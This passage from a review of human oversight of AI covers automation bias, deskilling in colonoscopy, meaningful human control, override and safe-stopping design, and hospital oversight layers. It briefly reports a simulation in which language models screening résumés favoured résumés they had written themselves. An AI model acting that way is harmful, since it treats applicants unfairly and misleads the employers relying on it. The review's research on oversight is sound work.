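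The paper reports this as an automation-bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). That figure understates how often pathologists follow wrong advice, because the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right or already agreed with them. Comparing 38 with 29 is more informative, since it suggests that these consultations did slightly more harm than good at the cut-off.

Some of the difficulty in catching an AI's mistakes isn't specific to AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes a test in which doctors read chest X-rays with advice they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. Inaccurate advice lowered their accuracy in both cases, so a hospital can't solve the problem simply by having a colleague give the first opinion instead of the software.

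Reviewers can also pass on a system's bias instead of removing it, or add their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a risk score failed to make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. Participants had anchored on the score, shifting their own estimates towards it.

### Do explanations help?

The evidence is mixed on whether having an AI explain itself helps people spot bad reasoning. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference, but in their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

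Learning from feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. People working with AI did worse than the better of people and AI alone when they received explanations without this feedback (g = −0.31), but tended to do better when they received both (g = 0.30).

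The positive result rests on 24 measurements, and its margin of error includes zero. No experiment gave feedback to only some of its participants, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. Feedback could still plausibly be the cause, because a person who never learns whether the AI was right has no way to discover which of its explanations to believe.

The effort needed to check an answer also matters. *Trusting the Tool* cites work suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. Sánchez makes a similar suggestion about medical AI. A box around a possible polyp shows a doctor where to look, and she can check it in a moment, but she has to redo most of the diagnosis to check a fluent paragraph that argues for a rare disease.

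Other changes to the interface can help. Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's advice reduced over-reliance in a 199-person experiment that Liu and colleagues describe. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors faced planted errors, and those who also saw accuracy ratings for the AI's advice scored 7.6 points higher.

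### Does working with AI erode skill?

The best-known modern test of Bainbridge's worry about unused skills comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software now highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing those from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. A Norwegian team led by Pedersen and Mori had doctors work without the software, then with it, then without it again.

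| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 |
| Unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Unaided detection after AI | 22.4% | 30.0% |

The Polish result alarmed many people because the doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) lists the study's weaknesses. It was observational, did not fully explain how patients were included, and omitted how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

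One imbalance that Zhou mentions weakens the sceptics' case. The later group included fewer women, and men in the study were more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised detection after the software arrived.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no lasting gain or loss in doctors' detection rates. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while the software was on. After its removal the rate was 36.3%, which was not distinguishable from the starting rate once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. Experienced doctors' rates hardly changed in any phase.

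The Norwegian trial is the stronger study because it followed the same doctors through a planned sequence, but it doesn't rule out skill loss. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. All seven were also gaining ordinary experience during the study, which could have hidden some loss. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the software, so they may never have come to rely on it.

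Both results could be true. The Polish study counted growths under 5 mm, which the Norwegian one left out. The Polish doctors also worked with AI on some days and without it on others, so they may have searched less carefully without losing the ability to search well. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a separate study by Okumura and colleagues of computer-aided detection as a reassuring sign.

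A different concern is that trainees who learn with AI assistance may never acquire the skill of finding adenomas without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials, none of which tested the doctors afterwards with the software off.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Berger and colleagues describe the typical experiment in the 2024 analysis as a single session with a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. In practice, a reviewer may do the job for years, know which colleagues to ask, and get feedback when a patient returns.

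Laboratory studies could overstate or understate how often people miss an AI's mistakes at work. Participants have little at stake, and experimenters often plant far more errors than a working system would make, so people may follow bad advice that they would question at work. But frequent errors also keep people alert, and a half-hour session can't reproduce years of uneventful night shifts or a manager who complains whenever a reviewer slows things down. These experiments are good evidence that people can be misled, but they can't reliably predict how often a particular workplace will miss an error.

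Field studies are rarer, and some are encouraging. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists. With AI, staff found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial shows that trained staff and AI worked well together on a narrow task, but not how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

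The effects of AI assistance can also differ between workers in the same workplace. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues an hour on average after getting an AI assistant. The less skilled agents gained the most, while the quality of the most skilled agents' work fell slightly. An organisation that looked only at the average would miss this decline in the work of the people best placed to catch the assistant's errors.

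Front-line staff can't see some failures, however attentive they are. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had tested the model independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out either figure.

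### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

Ben Green thinks that evidence of this kind undermines policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. In 2022 he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He also argues that the policies do harm. An agency can answer objections to a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. This makes the algorithm look acceptable, although the person cannot fix its flaws. When something goes wrong, blame falls on that person instead of the officials who chose the system.

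Sánchez describes a US health algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so the algorithm passed many of them over. Researchers estimated that predicting illness directly would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse who reviewed the selected patients one by one would have found people who did need care, and so could have missed the mistake, which was the designers' choice to predict cost instead of illness.

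Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify that choice and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public would be able to review both.

Defenders of oversight reply that most failures come from badly designed roles. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) agrees that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and must not be used to deflect accountability, but it often attributes failures to poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. According to Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), an overseer needs the power to affect what the system does, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on her judgement, and intentions that suit the role. A tired clerk with 30 seconds for each case and no authority to refuse lacks most of these, so her failure is weak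 evidence of what oversight could achieve.

Evidence supports this reply. People did better when they saw accuracy ratings or made their own judgement first, and the Swedish radiologists worked well with AI over a whole screening programme. But the reply is too easy if defenders can blame every failure on poor design after the event. To avoid that, they would have to say beforehand what a well-designed role should achieve, then measure whether it does.

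Even with better design, a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI and has no information it lacks may have no reliable way to tell its mistakes from its successes. Giving her more time or authority could then lead her to spoil more correct outputs. Her review might still be worthwhile if she has information the system lacks, such as what a patient wants, or if she can refuse an unlawful request.

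Green and those who blame poor design agree more than they seem to, since both reject human review that is only nominal. They disagree about what to do before an agency has shown that its oversight works. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until then, whereas those who blame poor design are more inclined to fix the reviewer's role. Fixing the role while the system runs is easier to defend for a tool that reorders a queue than for one that decides who goes to prison.

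## What has to be designed into a system so that people can control it?

A person who supervises an AI has only the information, time and controls that its designers gave her. In 2022 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert of Delft University of Technology and colleagues proposed four properties that designers should build in. The properties describe tracking (the system responds to the relevant human reasons) and tracing (its behaviour leads back to someone who understands it and their responsibility for it) in terms engineers can work with. On this view, a system needs at least some of each property to be under meaningful human control, but one with all four may still fall short, because how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

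### Explicit limits, including moral ones

Carmakers define an operational design domain for automated driving, the set of conditions it can handle, such as motorways in dry weather. A human driver is responsible outside those conditions. A moral operational design domain also covers how people ought to use the system. For example, a hammer can drive a nail or injure someone, but only the first use belongs in its moral domain. Everybody knows this about hammers, but somebody has to write down the limits for a complicated AI system.

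This property mainly serves tracking, because it defines which reasons the system should respond to. For an automated car, these reasons might include avoiding crashes, shortening journeys and giving elderly people more independence. It also helps tracing, since people who know the limits know what they are answerable for.

An engineer would list the places, users and tasks permitted for a system, then build in barriers to enforce those limits. Geofencing keeps a drone inside an approved area, and flight-envelope protection blocks a pilot's commands if they would take the aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because no sensor detects unfairness and people disagree about what fairness requires, so someone has to judge the cases near the boundary. For example, a car could stay on approved roads in approved weather and still frighten the cyclists it passes. An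 organisation that writes down the limits may also decide not to use AI for the job at all.

### Compatible representations

The second property resembles the shared mental model that a human-machine team needs, but it also covers the relevant human reasons. The person's and the AI's representations have to be compatible, though not necessarily identical. A car might represent a pedestrian as a position and a direction of movement, while the driver sees a child chasing a ball. If the car ought to be more careful around children, its representation leaves out something it needs. This property supports tracking because a system can't respond to a reason if it doesn't represent the relevant facts.

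Engineers can use coactive design to work out what information people and software need about each other, and can test the software's assumptions about people against real behaviour. Software can also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's aims from their actions, but people often act against their own aims, so the inference can be wrong. Perhaps the most dangerous mismatch between a person's assumptions and the software's is about who is in charge, as when a driver thinks the car is steering but the software has left the steering to the driver.

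### Responsibility that matches ability and authority

The third property draws on a rule from earlier work by the human-factors researcher Frank Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes a person's skill, information, tools and time. Authority is the control that the arrangement gives them. Nobody should have authority they are unable to use, or responsibility for something they have no authority to change. A driver who is allowed to brake at any moment but has lost track of the road has the first problem, and a safety officer who must answer for a tool she isn't allowed to switch off has the second.

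The ability to correct a system serves both conditions for meaningful human control. A person who has it can keep the system responsive to reasons, and can fairly answer for the result because they could have corrected it. To make correction possible, an engineer would provide an override, early warnings and training, or let the person and the machine share the controls continuously.

When the rule fails, the person becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a faulty design as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Van Diggelen gives the example of an automated car that unexpectedly hands full control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. The driver appears to be at fault, despite never having had the time or awareness to take control.

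### Links between the AI's actions and responsible people

The fourth property supports tracing and requires links in two directions. The forward link means that people who make morally important decisions, such as setting a threshold, know at the time that they are responsible for what the system does as a result. The backward link means that an investigator can start from a harmful outcome and find the human decisions behind it. This is stricter than the original tracing condition, which could be met if a suitable person existed, even if nobody could find them afterwards.

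Engineers would build logs, version histories and records of design choices. These can still fail when many people and several pieces of software contribute to one result. A log may also record that a manager approved 10,000 outputs without showing that she understood any of them.

### The hiring case, from start to finish

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the properties with an imaginary employer that uses software to screen applicants. Applicants record video answers to set questions, and the software scores traits such as creativity and conscientiousness from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned to do this from interviews with current employees and their annual performance ratings. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists everyone above it for the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer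 gets an explanation. The employer wants to save money and hire a more diverse staff, and thinks software is less prone to bias than people.

The employer has not set any moral limits. It wants a diverse workforce, but its software learns from data on current staff and will probably favour people like them. Applicants also have an interest in deciding how they present themselves. After consulting applicants and staff, the employer could use the tool only for jobs where it has checked that scores predict good work. It could also stop scoring facial expressions unless it can show that they matter, and offer a live interview to anyone whose face or speech the software may misread.

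The recruiter's and the software's representations of a trait aren't compatible either. A recruiter may take creativity to mean original solutions to a client's problem, while the software has only learned which ways of talking went with high ratings. Recruiters should define each trait for each job, tell applicants the definitions, and compare the software's scores with their own for the same recordings.

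The employer has plenty of authority over the software but little ability to control it. It can move the pass mark, but this changes only how many people pass, not how the software ranks them. If 400 people apply and 40 pass, a recruiter who watches only those 40 interviews will never find a good applicant among the other 360. If the software has wrongly rejected 36 people, a random sample of 30 rejected interviews would include about three of these applicants. Recruiters need to watch such a sample before any rejections go out, and they need the power to reinstate applicants or suspend the tool. Applicants need an explanation and a way to challenge the result.

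Finally, nothing links a rejection to the person responsible for it. Before setting the pass mark, the manager should see whom it would exclude, and then sign for the decision. For each applicant, the employer should keep the recording, the score, the software version, the pass mark and the name of any reviewer. Someone investigating an unfair rejection could then tell whether it came from the training data, the pass mark or the reviewer.

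Some evidence suggests that the extra human work is worthwhile. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. But removing the AI could discard useful information. In the two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés. Neither study tested the four properties themselves.

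### Who can change the system, and when?

The four properties describe a controllable system but are less specific about who keeps it controllable. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) derives nine principles from research on weapons, cars and health care. Several restate tracking, tracing or the sharing of control. The most useful additions are updating and redundancy.

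Calvert distinguishes distal updating, in which designers or regulators deliberately change the system or the operator's role, from proximal updating, in which the user or the software learns from experience. Redundancy means having a backup, such as a remote operator, in case the usual control fails. Calvert notes that the theory of meaningful human control had not previously included redundancy.

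The framework has three levels. The machine and its user are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Designers, trainers and the immediate surroundings form the next level, and government, regulators and society form the outer one. An organisation can use the framework to record what each party can change and look for gaps. In the hiring case, for example, recruiters might notice unfair scores but have no way to get the vendor to retrain the software.

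Calvert's own example is medical AI. The hospital would state in advance who has final responsibility for a diagnosis, doctors would approve each diagnosis before treatment, and the software would alert them when its confidence was low. Calvert sketches this design but does not test it, and the software would not alert doctors to a wrong diagnosis if its confidence was high. The paper also leaves out how to design software that responds to human reasons, which is probably the hardest part of tracking.

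Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) add a model of control over time in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. Safety engineers in the chemical industry draw a bow tie with a dangerous event at the knot, what leads up to it on the left, and ways to limit the damage on the right. Flemisch and colleagues put any critical situation at the knot and nest around it the person and machine, the larger systems they belong to, the organisation, society and the planet. People exercise direct control at the knot, as when a driver swerves, and indirect control beforehand, when they write the rules or design the machine.

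In the employer's diagram, the knot is the moment when the software is about to reject a good applicant. The training data and the pass mark are on the left, and the appeal is on the right. If an employer had tested its tool carefully but planned nothing for applicants the tool wrongly rejects, drawing the diagram would reveal the gap.

Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish effective control from meaningful control in their bow-tie model. A drug dealer may control an attack dog very effectively, but they reserve "meaningful" for cases like a police dog under its officer's control. Liu and Xu similarly warn that focusing only on efficiency and performance can erode meaningful control. The bow-tie model can't show whether control is sufficient, and Flemisch and colleagues call it a rough mind map.

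### Do uncertainty displays and explanations help?

An interface feature improves control if it helps people catch more errors, make fewer correct outputs wrong, or return the system to a safe state sooner. People may trust a system more or feel more in control of it without doing any of these things.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested ways of showing an AI's uncertainty with 192 people. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group was shown nothing about the AI's uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw one type of display: a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

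The shading made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers. The step-by-step scores also led people to do less checking of their own, such as searching the web, apparently because they treated the scores as a substitute. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The scores may not have been reliable enough to justify that trust. The shading was based on the probability the model gave each word. If that probability is split between "doctor" and "physician", the word will seem uncertain even if the sentence is true, and a model can give high probability to every word of a false sentence. The experimenters deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, because current methods are often overconfident. The experiment therefore shows the effects of typical displays, and more accurate ones might do better.

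Other studies also find that showing uncertainty changes how people feel more readily than how well they perform. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing a forecast's uncertainty made users less confident, but their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews work in which hedged wording led people to accept fewer AI answers but did not make people more accurate. It also cites a finding that people respond more to an AI's observed accuracy than to its stated confidence. A running record of the tool's right and wrong answers on similar cases may therefore be more useful than a confidence percentage beside each answer.

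Designers should not take a user's confidence as evidence that an explanation works. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer, still far below the 76% accuracy they were told the AI had achieved in the past. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's confidence averaged between 5.6 and 5.9 out of 7 whether the AI was right or wrong, and the type of explanation made no difference.

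The content of an explanation may matter more than its presence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. People can check such evidence themselves.

### Override, handover, safe stopping and logs

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of sharing a steering wheel, using questions based on three of the four properties. In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic in a car that steered itself. On every automated run, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. With shared control, the driver and the car both pushed on the wheel continuously. With traded control, the driver could take full control by pushing firmly enough,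 and the car began to take it back about a second after the driver stopped pushing.

Drivers reacted faster with shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. But slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like being in control than an early, small one. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when it resisted their steering less, although it was only following a pre-recorded path.

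The experiment was small, and its drivers were all 23 to 36 years old and from one university community. They had also been told to expect failures. The researchers detected drivers' responses differently in the two modes, which could explain part of the gap in reaction times. Even so, the results are a good reason to measure what drivers do as well as what they report.

Drivers said they felt more in control when they could easily override the system, and less in control when forces worked against their intentions or takeovers were abrupt. Designers also have to decide when an override ends. If the machine takes back control automatically, it may resume the behaviour the person was trying to stop, so it should at least make the change obvious.

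Alerts would not have helped in this experiment because the car didn't detect its own failure. When a machine does detect a problem, the alert has to leave enough time for a person to notice it, understand the situation and act. Suppose a driver needs eight seconds for this. At 120 km/h, the car will travel about 267 metres in that time. If its sensors recognise an obstacle only 150 metres ahead, the driver gets 4.5 seconds, so the car has to brake by itself.

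Safe stopping means putthe system into a safe state when nobody responds in time. A car might pull over, a hiring tool might hold all rejections until a recruiter returns, and a tool that prioritizes scans with signs of bleeding might go back to listing them in order of arrival. Designers have to choose that state in advance and test that the system can reach it from any situation. The right choice can depend on the situation, since stopping a car in a tunnel may be worse than letting it drive on slowly.

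Logs help people find and correct problems later, but not at the moment of failure. A useful log records what the machine did, what the person could see, and how long they had to respond. Without the last two, an investigator might blame a driver for failing to do something in 4.5 seconds that takes eight.

### Can anyone specify the limits in advance?

A common objection to the first property is that nobody can list every situation a system will meet, especially when the system and its surroundings keep changing. For example, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated employers that use language models to screen résumés. The models chose four résumés for interviews from each pool of five human-written and five AI-written ones with the same underlying content. A fair screener would choose two of each on average, but each model favoured résumés it had written. An employer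 that set its limits before applicants had chatbots would be unlikely to have included a rule about this.

Designers can list the conditions in which they have tested the system and require it to hand over control or stop everywhere else, so its limits don't have to anticipate every situation. This works well for roads and weather, which a machine can often recognise, but less well when a new situation looks like an old one, as when a résumé written by AI looks like one written by a person.

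The other reply is that people can monitor the limits and revise them, which is Calvert's distal updating. But monitoring finds only errors that leave evidence. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job, much as the city with the food inspectors learned nothing about South. To find out, the employer would have to interview, and perhaps hire, some people the tool had rejected.

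Who revises the limits also matters. Calvert counts software that learns from experience as one way to improve control. But *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) argues that if an AI agent adapts by itself, the relevant people would probably lose their moral understanding of it. Tracing could then weaken even as the software's results improved. A reasonable compromise is to let the software propose a change and have a person approve it after seeing how the change performs on test cases.

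Revision works best when early mistakes are small and reversible, as when an employer can call back a rejected applicant. Automated trading helped send prices plunging in the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, which Flemisch and colleagues use as an example of lost control, and the extra regulations came only afterwards. If the first serious error could be disastrous, the limits need to start narrow, and the people in charge should widen them only when tests support it.

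## What must an organisation do to keep control while the system runs?

An organisation needs someone who will notice when the system's limits need revising and who has the time and authority to revise them. Designers can provide a stop button, but the organisation using the system decides who is on shift, how many cases they handle, and what happens to them if they press the button.

### Layers of oversight for one hospital tool

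Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the job itself, the software, the people who use it and the rules they work under. People in the oversight layer monitor the task layer and intervene in it, and their work usually needs to be divided further. Real-time oversight means checking single outputs so that someone can correct them before they do harm. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases and using them to change the software, the training or the procedures. Compliance oversight means checking the arrangement against the law, contracts and the terms of the regulator's approval.

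Their examples include a head-CT tool much like the bleeding detector. In simplified form, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Who | What they see | What they may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Radiologists and emergency doctors | The scan, the flag and the patient's notes | The diagnosis and the treatment |
| Real-time oversight | The radiologist reporting the scan | The same, plus the regions the tool highlights and its confidence | This one output, the order of the list |
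| Systemic oversight | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Flag rates, overrides, missed bleeds, fault reports | The tool's settings, staff training, which patients it covers, whether it runs |
| Compliance oversight | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits, reports of harm, signs of unapproved use | They can order retraining, or restrict or withdraw the tool |

The same radiologist can appear in the first two rows, because the layers describe duties and not individuals.

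Suppose the hospital installs a scanner that produces thicker slices. The radiologists find a few more bleeds on unflagged scans and correct each miss, but none of them can tell whether the tool has got worse or they have just had a bad week. The safety officer is better placed to tell, though her figures are noisier than she might expect. If the hospital sees 50 subdural and epidural bleeds a month, the tool will miss about four with thin slices and about nine with thick ones. An alarm set to sound at nine misses a month would give a false alarm about once in 40 months before the change, but would fail to sound in nearly half of all months after it.

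She would do better to monitor slice thickness directly, and better still to be told about the scanner before it arrives. The clinical lead could then suspend the tool for that scanner until staff have tested the tool at a lower threshold, while the compliance officer checks that its clearance covers such scans.

A change in the mix of patients is harder to spot. If the hospital opens a neurosurgery ward, the tool will start to receive scans of people who have just had surgery. Gaube and colleagues list these scans among the images such tools handle badly. Radiologists might notice more false flags on that ward, and a senior radiologist could confirm this by comparing flag rates between wards. In the worked example, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected groups and report the problem to the vendor.

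All of this depends on information moving between the layers, but when people in one layer correct an error, those in the next may not hear about it. If a radiologist catches a bleed that the tool missed and the patient comes to no harm, nobody files an incident report, so the safety officer never learns that the tool failed. A department therefore has to record the errors its staff catch as well as the ones they miss. Air traffic control organisations similarly log software errors even when they don't lead to a safety incident.

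### How good does the oversight have to be?

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective, which they call handover, error detection and synergy.

Handover means that people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. For the CT tool, this could simply mean reading scans in order of arrival. But if scans stop reaching the tool's server, they will all appear on the worklist without a flag, just as they would if the tool had found no bleeds. The screen has to distinguish "no bleed found" from "not analysed", or nobody will know to take over.

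Error detection means that somebody notices when a running tool is wrong and decides whether to override it. Synergy means that people and the tool together do better than either would alone, which also requires people to accept the tool's correct outputs. Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews found that combinations of people and AI fall short of synergy on average. A hospital can't know whether it has achieved synergy unless it measures how well the radiologists and the tool each do alone.

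The choice affects staffing. A department that only needs handover can manage with people who know how to run the list without the tool. One that relies on its radiologists to catch missed bleeds must give them time to read the unflagged scans properly. A department could easily staff only for handover but still tell patients that its radiologists catch the tool's mistakes.

### What the overseer needs

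*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

The person overseeing a system has causal power if she can change the outcome. This doesn't always require a stop button. If a tool recommends university applicants, she may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. But she has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken, or if her colleagues ignore her objections by default.

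Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the system, the risk and her own options to choose an action that helps. Self-control means that she can decide on that action and carry it out. She may lack self-control because she is exhausted or, even if she is rested, because her job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

A supervisor has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A recruiter may have to check a hiring tool for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who seem less suitable. The radiologist faces a milder conflict if her manager judges her on how fast she clears the list.

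A sceptic could say that these conditions are true almost by definition, since "sufficient" knowledge is whatever knowledge turns out to be enough. Sterz and colleagues say they left the amount open intentionally, because it varies by setting. The list is therefore a poor test of whether oversight is adequate, but a good way to diagnose why it failed. It can help establish, for example, whether nobody acted on the overseer's objections, which more training won't fix, or the overseer hadn't slept, which more authority won't fix.

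The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on responsibility for a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Although this finding concerns only how people felt, an employer who takes away an overseer's power to act may also take away some of her reason to stay informed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops about the overseer's job, argues that designers can't keep out people who mean harm, but can make the work satisfying enough that good intentions are more likely.

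### Workload, training and the authority to stop

Organisations tend to plan for average workloads, but delays depend on how close a person is to being fully occupied. Imagine a radiologist who answers queries from several AI tools. Each tool sends her five doubtful outputs an hour, and each output takes her two minutes on average. With four tools she is busy for 40 minutes an hour. If the queries arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of four minutes:

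average wait = time per query × busy share / (1 − busy share) = 2 × (2/3) / (1/3) = 4

A fifth tool raises her busy time to 50 minutes and the average wait to ten minutes. A sixth fills the hour, and the queue keeps growing. A manager who had seen her cope well with four tools would have little warning of this.

Air traffic control supervisors manage workload by watching how much traffic each controller has, then splitting busy sectors of airspace between controllers or merging quiet ones. A hospital could likewise send queries from some of its tools to a second radiologist once the first is busy more than, say, two-thirds of the time.

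The organisation also needs to protect the time overseers have for each case. An overseer who has only a split second to override an output may have no real power over it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can have a similar effect when they reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A department that bought the tool to save time has to decide how much of the saved time its staff will spend checking the tool.

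In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) criticise regulations for assuming that people can oversee AI without giving them a way to develop the ability. They propose education at every level, from school to professional training. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later. A hospital could therefore start more narrowly, by having radiologists practise on its own scans that the tool got wrong and repeat the exercise after each update.

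Overseers who have the authority to override a system may still not use it if doing so is unpleasant. Having to justify decisions can make overseers more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who must file a report after every override may let a bad output pass if she doubts she could explain her objection. One solution is to also ask her to justify a random sample of the outputs she accepts, so that the burden of accepting is closer to that of overriding. Managers should also judge an override by what she knew at the time, because she will learn to stop raising alarms if they count every honest false alarm against her.

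An organisation must also keep enough backup capacity to work safely when it stops the system. Air traffic organisations often keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. A hospital that has cut its night shift because the tool works well has no such reserve, so its radiologists may hesitate to switch the tool off even when the rules allow it.

Staff need to know whom to tell about a problem they can't handle alone. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring tool and found a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave a problem to the other. A hospital can reduce that risk for its own AI tools by naming one person who decides whether to suspend a tool, with a deputy for nights. It can also require that person to tell whoever raised the alarm what was done about it, since staff may otherwise conclude that reporting problems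 is pointless.

### Before, during and after use

Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues drew up a grid for autonomous weapons that adds the question of when people exercise control. Its columns are the periods before, during and after use. Its rows are the technical layer (the machine), the socio-technical layer (people working with the machine) and the governance layer (institutions that supervise both). Here is the grid filled in for the bleeding detector:

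| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Staff set the threshold and test it on local scans | The tool warns staff when it cannot analyse a scan | Logs show each result and the software version |
| Socio-technical | Radiologists learn what the tool tends to miss | Radiologists override wrong outputs | The department reviews missed bleeds and explains its decisions |
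| Governance | A committee approves the tool and names who may stop it | ? | The committee reviews incidents and revises its approval |

The question mark stands for the gap that Verdiesen and colleagues found in the research literature. Institutions set conditions beforehand and review events afterwards, but nobody independent monitors the system while it runs, so reviewers later have to rely on the account of the people under review. Gaube and colleagues' compliance layer could fill this gap in principle. In their radiology example, however, compliance staff work mostly from scheduled audits and reports of serious incidents, so the tool might perform badly for months before any of them checked it.

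Verdiesen and colleagues also compared the grid with Dutch military practice. After each use of a weapon, Dutch forces file a report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor. The government also evaluates each mission for parliament. But the lessons often don't reach the mandate for the next mission, because the UN or NATO writes the mandate and a national government conducts the review. Adjustments happen more often where the armed forces control both the review and the rules, as when they revise their own rules for using force. A hospital has the same difficulty with a software vendor. It can change its own protocol the day after a bad incident, but it may never find out whether its report to the vendor affected the next version.

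### Agreeing on changes in advance

Every update reopens questions that the organisation settled when it approved the system. The most developed method for handling this is the predetermined change control plan, the kind of plan that lets the maker of Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity change its tool without a new filing. The plans are optional, and the US regulator reviews them together with a new medical device. The current FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

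- a description of each planned change, specific enough to test
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against criteria fixed beforehand, and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The device must keep its original intended use, and every change should maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer also has to keep its test data separate, so that it doesn't test the new version on cases the model has already learned from.

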